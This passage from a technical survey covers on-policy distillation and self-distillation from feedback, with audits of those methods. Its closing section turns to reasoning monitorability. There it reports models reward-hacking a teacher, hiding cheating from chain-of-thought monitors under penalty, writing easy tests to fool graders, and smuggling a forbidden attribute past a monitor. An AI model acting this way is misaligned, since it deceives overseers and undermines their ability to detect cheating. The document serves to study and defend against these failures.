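In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Hong, Motwani and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied the same puzzle. They taught 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models with two kinds of teacher: a model of the same size that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and a larger model from the same family. The larger teachers had higher benchmark scores, yet their students barely improved.

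The team splits the size of an update into how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, how easily the student's parameters can change in response, and how much the corrections at different positions reinforce one another. Even when the predictions differ a lot, the student may change little if the corrections cancel out. The strongest corrections from the teachers trained with reinforcement learning fell more often at the start of sentences and at points where the model decides how to proceed, while those from the larger teachers fell more often on digits and technical facts.

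Hong and colleagues also found that copying teacher texts could prepare a weak student for on-policy distillation even when it didn't noticeably improve accuracy on its own. On-policy distillation raised pass@k on AIME problems for $k$ up to 32 when the student had enough preparation, but the student's writing could otherwise degenerate.

### Repetition that the teacher approves

On-policy distillation can go wrong even though Thinking Machines Lab described the reverse KL divergence as "unhackable", because a low value always means behaviour that the teacher considers likely. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base without a warm-up. The student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher hit the limit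 in 2.1% of its responses and never showed severe repetition.

The training loss had fallen smoothly, so the student had learned to produce what the teacher scored highly. Before training, the team had ranked the student's responses by those scores, and overlong, repetitive ones ranked highest. This may be because another repetition is easy to predict once a text has repeated a sentence several times. The teacher would then give each further repetition a high score, even though it would not have started the loop itself.

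This is reward hacking with the teacher as the reward model. Cui and colleagues reduced it either by fine-tuning the student first or by leaving out rollouts that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Even in a well-run pipeline, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports, some benchmark scores peaked within a few updates of distillation and then declined.

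### Coverage and unfamiliar tasks

Cui and colleagues found that distillation, when it worked, only sharpened the student, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its two teachers were versions of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. With one teacher, accuracy on AIME 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew to 256. For problems that only the trained student had solved, the team drew 768 more attempts from the starting model and checked solutions by hand. After that, there were no problems that only the trained student could solve.

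The starting model solved 73 problems in total, and the two trained students solved 65 and 63. These totals overstate the loss, because only the starting model got extra attempts. The result also covers only teachers derived from the student's own starting model, so it doesn't conflict with the higher pass@64 in the Qwen3 report, where the teachers were much larger and the student had first learned to imitate their texts.

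In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how distilled models perform beyond the training problems. They trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets and distilled each into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K and MATH500, the students averaged 97% of their teachers' scores. On three harder contests, the students scored 8.6 points below the starting model, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

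The team grouped the benchmarks by whether the specialists had kept their accuracy on them, so the teachers were bound to show some loss on the harder group. A test with Qwen3-32B as the teacher was more informative. That model does better than the starting model on the contests, but its students still fell 3 points below the starting model. When the team replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with a broader dataset, the student did better than the starting model on all five tests. The narrow choice of problems therefore seems to have caused much of the loss, and large developers train on far broader sets.

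Combining skills was harder. A student with one teacher for programming and another for long documents improved on both, but its score on programming questions about long documents stayed at 44%, compared with 50% and 58% for its teachers. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored a relative 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Mixed reinforcement learning did no better, falling 26% short on average. But in a toy arithmetic task, it eventually overtook distillation, which stalled at 80–90% accuracy on combinations absent from training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a verifier can keep correcting a model where its teachers are imperfect.

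### Can a student pass its teacher?

The training loss is zero when the student is identical to its teacher, so the objective does not reward the student for surpassing it. Students have still outscored individual teachers on some benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Ultra beat its specialist teacher by 4 points on Terminal Bench, and MiMo-V2-Flash matched its teachers or beat them by at most 1.8 points on five of seven tests.

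A student with several teachers can combine their skills. Nvidia found that its student's lead on Terminal Bench came largely from data-science tasks, and suspects that the student had learned useful habits from the specialist in office work. A student can also keep an ability that its teacher lost. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the starting model acted as a second teacher on programming problems. The student scored 67.5% on AIME 2025, above both the starting model and the specialist, whose narrow training had lowered its score.

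These gains come from mixing abilities that some model already has. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes going beyond those abilities by extrapolation. The method takes the difference between the teacher and a reference model, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning, and pushes the student further in the same direction. This could help if the teacher's training stopped early, but the signal doesn't show where moving in that direction stops leading to correct answers. A verifier or a new round of reinforcement learning starting from the student can provide that check.

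## Training trials of feedback in words

A teacher model's probabilities show which tokens to change. Many tasks also supply an explanation, which training on outcome rewards reduces to one number. For example, compilers print error messages, test suites list the cases that failed, judges write critiques, and many datasets include reference solutions.

In 2026, several groups trained models directly on feedback in words and reported large gains over GRPO. An audit that October found that one of the best-known methods did not make models better at new programming problems, and that another method's gains did not come from the reference solutions it used. The most convincing results so far come from methods that keep an outcome reward and add critiques from a larger model.

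### One wrong program

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The model writes a single line that divides the sum of the list by its length. This works for every list except the empty one, where it divides by zero.

| Feedback | Content | What a learner can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | At least one test failed |
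| Error message | Division by zero in line 2, for an empty list | Where the program fails, and on which input |
| Critique | "The formula is right, but return 0 for an empty list before dividing" | What to keep and what to change |
| Reference solution | A complete correct program | What a right answer looks like, but not which part of the attempt was wrong |

A program made of random characters would also get a 0. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, even though their error messages might point to eight different mistakes.

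Most of the methods below turn the words into a training signal with the help of a language model that has read them.

### Scoring an attempt again with hindsight

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a form of on-policy distillation where the teacher is the same model, shown feedback on its own attempt. After the model writes a rollout $y$ for a problem $x$, the software runs the program in $y$ and collects feedback $f$. The model then scores the tokens of $y$ again with $f$ in its context, and an update moves the probabilities it gives without $f$ toward those it gives with $f$.

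The loss is the reverse KL divergence from ordinary on-policy distillation, with the feedback added to the teacher's prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ stands for parameters that stay fixed during the update. This amounts to a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

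$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In the averaging program, the model might start the function body with "return" 90% of the time and with "if" 8% of the time. After it reads the error message, these probabilities might change to 20% and 78%, which gives advantages of −1.50 for "return" and +2.28 for "if". The formula itself is correct, so its tokens get advantages close to zero.

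If another rollout in the group passed all the tests, SDPO shows the teacher that program instead of the error message. SDPO therefore also works on tasks that return only pass or fail, as long as some rollouts pass. Scoring the tokens again adds little compute to each update. The teacher's parameters have to change slowly, because training eventually diverged when the teacher always used the latest parameters.

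Hübotter and colleagues tested GRPO and SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

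SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense because SDPO depends on how well the model can work out its mistake from the feedback.

### Scoring an attempt against a reference solution

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions from a dataset. In their method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher's prompt contains the problem, a correct solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher then scores the student's rollout. Because the solutions come from outside the model, it can in principle learn from them even when all its rollouts fail. Differences in style dominated the training signal at first, so the team capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss.

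With Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD beat GRPO on three sets of contest problems after the same number of updates. It also used far fewer tokens, because its training rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens, while GRPO's could run to about 16,000. Within 100 updates, more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward, so they provided no training signal.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before they answer. Zhao and colleagues also switched this mode on for the teacher and off for the student.

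### The audit of SDPO

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, published an audit of both methods. They noticed that SDPO's programming test used the same problems as its training. The model trained with half of each problem's test cases and was then scored on all of them. This score measures whether the programs are correct, but not whether the model can solve new problems.

The audit used half of the problems for training and the other half for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 updates, averaged over four random seeds.

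| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The model trained with SDPO wrote programs that mostly passed test cases not used in training, so it had learned correct solutions, but only to the training problems. It also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem than a model trained with GRPO.

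SDPO's original lead depended partly on when training stopped. After 80 updates, about the point at which Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods, SDPO was ahead on the training problems with all three models. But GRPO overtook it with both Qwen models after about 160 updates.

The training half had only about 65 problems. The original run used about 20,000 rollouts in 80 updates, so 200 updates at that rate would mean more than 700 attempts at each problem. GRPO still improved on new problems under these conditions, so repetition alone can't explain SDPO's failure. But SDPO might overfit less on a dataset with thousands of problems, which the audit didn't test.

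Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use, and tested each trained model on all five subjects. On the training subject, average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. Accuracy often rose faster with SDPO early in training.

Training on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points with SDPO, but raised it by about 1 point with GRPO. After SDPO training on physics, for example, accuracy on tool use fell from 58% to 13%, although this varied a lot between seeds. Training on tool use was an exception. SDPO then raised average accuracy on the other subjects by 0.9 points, and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

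Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they had trained their models on programming and tested them on general knowledge, writing and following instructions. How much a model appears to forget evidently depends on both the training subject and the tests.

### The audit of OPSD

To find out what the reference solution contributes, the audit removed it from the teacher's prompt or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. It also tried teachers with thinking mode off. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of contest problems, tested with the student's thinking mode off or on.

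| Training | Solution shown to the teacher | Student's thinking off | Student's thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| GRPO with thinking off | – | 23.7% | 64.3% |
| Copying the reference solutions | – | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| OPSD, teacher's thinking on | Correct one | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| OPSD, teacher's thinking on | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| OPSD, teacher's thinking on | Another problem's | 33.2% | 65.1% |
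| OPSD, teacher's thinking off | Correct one | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| OPSD, teacher's thinking off | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| OPSD, teacher's thinking off | Another problem's | 19.1% | 64.9% |

The large gains appear only when the teacher's thinking mode is on and the student's is off, and they are largest when the teacher doesn't see a solution. In one rollout that the team examined token by token, removing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities.

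The students had learned to think at length even with thinking mode switched off. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% of them contained the marker that closes a thinking section, although the prompt had already closed that section.

The pattern held across model sizes. In 18 comparisons, the correct solution gave the best average only three times, each time by less than a point. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the solution often did some harm, but a solution to a different problem worked about as well as the correct one.

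Other studies suggest that a teacher's extra context can help without containing the answer. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also gave the teacher worked solutions to other problems, and attributes part of OPSD's effect to the way added text changes the teacher's behaviour. *B-OPSD* (2026) replaces the solution with the model's own brief about the problem, and reports that such briefs can be useful without any verified solution.

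### Where the updates point

The case for self-distillation assumes that feedback turns the model into a better version of itself. Suppose it turned the model into the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. With $\pi^*$ held fixed, the gradient of the self-distillation loss would be

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\log Z - \tfrac{R(y)}{\beta}\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)].$$

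The $\log Z$ term drops out for the same reason a baseline does. Reducing the loss would then move the parameters in exactly the direction that raises the average reward.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested a consequence of this. They computed each method's gradient on its training problems and measured its cosine similarity to GRPO's gradient on held-out problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

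| Model and task | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | +0.118 | −0.172 to −0.157 (six versions of OPSD) |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | +0.121 | −0.167 (SDPO) |
| Qwen3-14B, programming | +0.070 | +0.013 (SDPO) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, programming | +0.422 | +0.062 (SDPO) |

In mathematics, all 24 combinations of Qwen model and OPSD version had negative similarity. With Olmo, the values were slightly positive but too close to zero to interpret. Self-distillation gradients varied much less between seeds than GRPO's did, so the method gives a low-noise signal, but that signal doesn't point toward higher reward on new problems.

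This test is weaker evidence than the accuracy results. It uses a GRPO gradient as the standard, which favours GRPO, and it measures only the first step from the starting model. It is also a poor guide to a whole run, since copying the reference solutions had a similarity of −0.075 on Qwen3-8B but raised accuracy from 19.3% to 50.0% with thinking mode off.

The audit covers models from two families, each with at most 14 billion parameters, and only tasks with a verifier. It examines SDPO and OPSD in their original forms. It leaves out newer versions, as well as methods that keep GRPO and use the feedback only to adjust how much credit each token gets.

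### Changing the loss or training the teacher

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that moving toward a better teacher can make a student worse. Suppose a model has three ways to answer, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback (student) | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.35 |
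| With feedback (teacher) | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |

The feedback helps on average. But the largest mismatch is in the middle column, where the student's probability is 60 times the teacher's, and this mismatch mainly determines SDPO's loss. In an idealised small step, the update takes probability from the middle answer and gives about 80% of it to the worst answer and 20% to the best. This replaces a reward of 0.5 with an average of 0.2, so the student gets worse. Enough training would still bring the student up to the teacher's level if the teacher never changed, but in SDPO the teacher changes along with the student, so this isn't guaranteed.

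Their method, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\pi_S(v)$ instead, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. In the same idealised setting, this moves the student straight toward the teacher. DistIL also accounts for how an early token affects later disagreement between teacher and student. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO.

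DistIL also improved a model by training it on 738 mathematics problems that it couldn't solve even once, using reference solutions as feedback. On AIME 2025, it beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO's scores didn't change, because no rollout earned a reward. A stronger comparison would have let GRPO train on easier problems. The OPSD audit is also a reason to repeat the experiment with reference solutions from other problems.

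Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that self-distillation stalls because nothing trains the teacher to use feedback. Their method, VPD, gives each rollout the score

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, f)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

and trains the teacher to give correct rollouts higher scores than incorrect ones. This is the same kind of log ratio that implicit process reward models use. The student then learns from the improved teacher as in SDPO, with one teacher update for every five student updates. Training takes 30–55% longer.

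On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2% with VPD, 74.4% with SDPO and 73.1% with GRPO. VPD and DistIL each beat SDPO by about 2 points at programming, but they followed SDPO's test setup, so those results don't show progress on new problems.

In mathematics, SDPO's training collapsed, VPD's also collapsed but later, and GRPO remained the best method, with 83.8% on MATH500. The same happened with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model that did not yet follow instructions well. Such a model may not interpret the feedback well enough to serve as its own teacher.

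Several studies that Adhinarta and colleagues cite offer another explanation for the failures in mathematics. A teacher that has seen the answer rarely writes words of doubt such as "wait" or "perhaps". A student trained to match it gives shorter answers, but is also less likely to go back and correct its mistakes. This may do little harm on a multiple-choice science question but a lot in a long derivation.

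### Critiques of the model's own attempt

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write a critique of each attempt by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama then tried again with the critique in its prompt. Users won't supply a critique when they ask a question, so the team wanted to improve the first attempt. Rewarding both attempts with ordinary GRPO mostly improved only the second, so they tried two additions.

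*Self-distillation* (RLTF-SD) trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original problem alone. The advantage of a second attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight second attempts are, each second attempt gets an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the second attempts, giving each an advantage of zero.

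*Feedback modelling* (RLTF-FM) keeps the usual reward and also trains the model to predict the critique of its attempt. Every token of the critique provides a training signal, even when the attempt fails.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
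| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Song and colleagues also ran the kind of control that undermined OPSD. They replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered.

The gains are largest on puzzles, where the test closely resembles the training data, and much smaller in mathematics. The critic is far larger than the student, so some of the improvement is probably distillation from a stronger model, with the student learning from the model's sentences instead of its token probabilities. A student of the critic's size might gain much less.

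The approach can also work without a verifier. Llama models were trained on story writing and then tested on a broader set of writing tasks. The model trained with self-distillation scored 6.7 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the one trained with GRPO. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the scores.

The form of the critique may matter too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave a self-distillation teacher based on Qwen3-1.7B either a reference solution or a critique as context. A 32-billion-parameter model that had seen the reference solution wrote the critique, copying the student's correct steps word for word and rewriting the first wrong one. Average accuracy was 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique.

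Their plots of token advantages suggest a reason. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the student's, so the teacher gave lower probabilities to nearly all of the student's tokens, even in a correct rollout. With the critique, the penalty fell mainly on tokens around the mistake, and the correct steps before it got positive advantages. Telling the teacher that a step was correct, without repeating the step, did not have this effect.

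The evidence is weak because the test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint on those same problems. The 5.3-point lead over reference solutions amounts to 19 of 360 attempts. The comparison with GRPO is weaker still because both self-distillation runs paired a teacher in thinking mode with a student with thinking mode off, and that pairing produced most of OPSD's gains in the audit. The comparison between the critique and the reference solution avoids this problem because both runs used the same pairing.

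### Revising the prompt instead of the weights

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used written feedback without training the model at all. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and improves them in a loop:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that do best on some of the validation problems, even if their average is lower.
2. It runs the model with this prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the transcripts, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
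3. A language model reads these and rewrites the instructions.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on the batch, it joins the pool.

One system in the study answers questions that need information from several documents. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA's version includes, for example, an instruction to name the wider region in the next search if the question is about that region but the first document gives the population of a small parish.

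With Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task. Other teams have used up to hundreds of thousands, according to the same paper, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. GEPA is most attractive when rollouts are expensive or only the developer can change the model's weights.

A better prompt can only draw on skills the model already has. Feedback Descent, another method that revises text without changing the weights, scored 5.5% on Knights and Knaves in Song and colleagues' experiments, no better than the untrained model. In story writing, it scored 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for GRPO. Written lessons may be enough to teach a model what readers want, but not to teach it reasoning it can't yet do.

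### Support for each kind of feedback

When the feedback is *the model's own successful rollouts*, the gains on familiar science questions have held up best. The audit confirmed that SDPO often learns faster at first, and VPD and DistIL both improved on SDPO's results. However, this feedback gives the model no outside information beyond what is in GRPO's rewards. The audit also found a large loss of accuracy in other subjects, a risk that the main VPD and DistIL results don't cover.

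*Reference solutions* contain useful information, but just putting one in the teacher's prompt seems a poor way to pass it on. Using one to correct the model's own attempt looks more promising. Both the step-aligned critiques and the corrections in the InT experiments by Yang and colleagues did this.

*Critiques* have the best evidence that their content matters, from the control by Song and colleagues. That evidence comes from training that also uses an outcome reward, a combination the audit doesn't cover. Combining the two signals doesn't always help. Li and colleagues tested three ways of mixing SDPO with GRPO in a single update. On science questions, all three did worse than SDPO alone with Qwen3-8B, but two did better with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

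*Error messages* are hard to judge from the main SDPO experiments because those experiments reused the training problems. But Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to one hard problem at a time, where overfitting does no harm because the only goal is to solve that problem. GRPO can't learn anything in this setting until a rollout succeeds, whereas SDPO can learn from the error message that each failed program produces.

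The researchers tested SDPO on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for independent sampling and 36% for a long conversation that kept the earlier feedback in the prompt. SDPO also needed about a third as many attempts as the other two methods to reach a 22% chance of success.

SDPO's lead over independent sampling is about one problem in nine. SDPO first solved one of the problems after 321 attempts, while neither of the other methods solved it in 2,750. Error messages can therefore lead a model to a solution it would rarely find by sampling, but one problem isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

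## Tests of whether the written reasoning stays sound and honest

Most of the trials so far compared training signals by accuracy. But developers also want to read a model's written reasoning, to check it and to notice when the model games its grader. A model can earn an outcome reward by reaching the right answer through wrong or hidden means. If the reward depends on the reasoning instead, the model can earn it with reasoning that only looks right.

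In experiments, small models trained on outcome rewards often wrote reasoning that had little effect on their answers, and models penalised for what they wrote learned to hide shortcuts. A proposed method, MONA, removes one incentive to cheat by rewarding each step according to how useful it is expected to be. However, it reduces performance somewhat, and the published tests are simple.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers, even though models sometimes leave their actual thinking out of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says a monitor can search the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It therefore recommends that developers consider how their training choices affect monitoring.

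### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of written reasoning before and after RLVR.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The team cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. With $T$ tokens of reasoning in total,

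$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_k, p_T).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. Suppose a model gives its final answer a 5% chance throughout the first half of its reasoning and a 95% chance from then on. With base-2 logarithms, its CIR is about 0.36. If the chance is 95% from the first token onward, the CIR is zero because the probability of the final answer didn't change during the reasoning.

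*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader can infer the answer from the reasoning alone. The team deleted the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o mini work it out twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two results agree. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with no earlier RLVR training, on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

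Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected performance by training other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the models that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first scored 18 points higher.

The policy gradient helps explain this. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, careful working and empty phrases get the same average reward, so training doesn't favor the careful working. In one task about transforming matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A reader who took that plan as an explanation of the answer would be misled, even if the model wasn't concealing anything.

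This result may not apply to harder problems. A small model can learn to rotate a matrix without writing out the steps, but it is much less likely to solve a long contest problem that way. CIR rose on some tasks, including geometry and the Countdown number puzzle.

Two changes to the training helped. For eight tasks where both measures were near zero, the team fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before running RLVR. The table shows approximate values after RLVR.

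| Examples of expert reasoning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger sets of them.

The other change, which needed no expert, was to add either SR or CIR to the outcome reward. This generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could game the SR reward by restating the question in its reasoning, so the team also computed a stricter version with such restatements removed, and that score rose too. Rewarding the reasoning can therefore work, at least in these runs with small models.

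Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is honest or even correct. If a model writes out a plan to cheat and then follows it, the plan can determine the answer and let a reader infer the answer from it.

### Penalties on what a model writes

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, found that a weaker model could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a stronger model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that this monitor flagged, the stronger model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and often kept cheating.

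Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 20% of the time, a cheat always passes, and the penalty for mentioning the cheat is 0.9. The average reward is then 0.2 for honest work, 0.1 for cheating openly and 1.0 for cheating silently. The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the most, however large the penalty is.

Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, after accidentally applying a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. It estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The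 share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though cheating increased.

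In a comparable run after Google stopped putting this pressure on the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence is one small run. The effect may also vary between model families. Cheng notes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, which could make it easier for Gemini models to learn to hide things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

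Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning without meaning to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, learned to hack their tasks while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them. The penalty probably caused this because it applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. The starting model would rarely announce a cheat, so announcing one is penalised more than writing an ordinary-looking solution.

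Changes to a model's architecture could leave less of its reasoning in readable text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. A monitor that reads only text would miss any reasoning done this way.

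### MONA and the safety case for judging steps

The safety case for step feedback doesn't depend on accuracy. In their study of step labels, Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding steps people endorse trains the model to follow a process people can understand, whereas an outcome reward encourages any process that gets the right result. Early evidence supported this. In the best results of the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, faulty reasoning behind correct answers became much rarer.

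However, reinforcement learning normally credits a step with later rewards as well as its own. A model can therefore learn to take an innocent-looking early step because it makes a later check easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what counts toward the credit for an action $a_t$:

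$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} r_j\Big], \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step seems useful to the overseer in advance.

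Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough tests and very easy tests both earn 0.9. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on only the 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

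Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they prompted to start as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote easy tests and earned high measured rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Both methods used the same step rewards, so the difference came from how far back each method assigned credit.

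In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through subtle differences in the summary, without triggering the monitor. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed too. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

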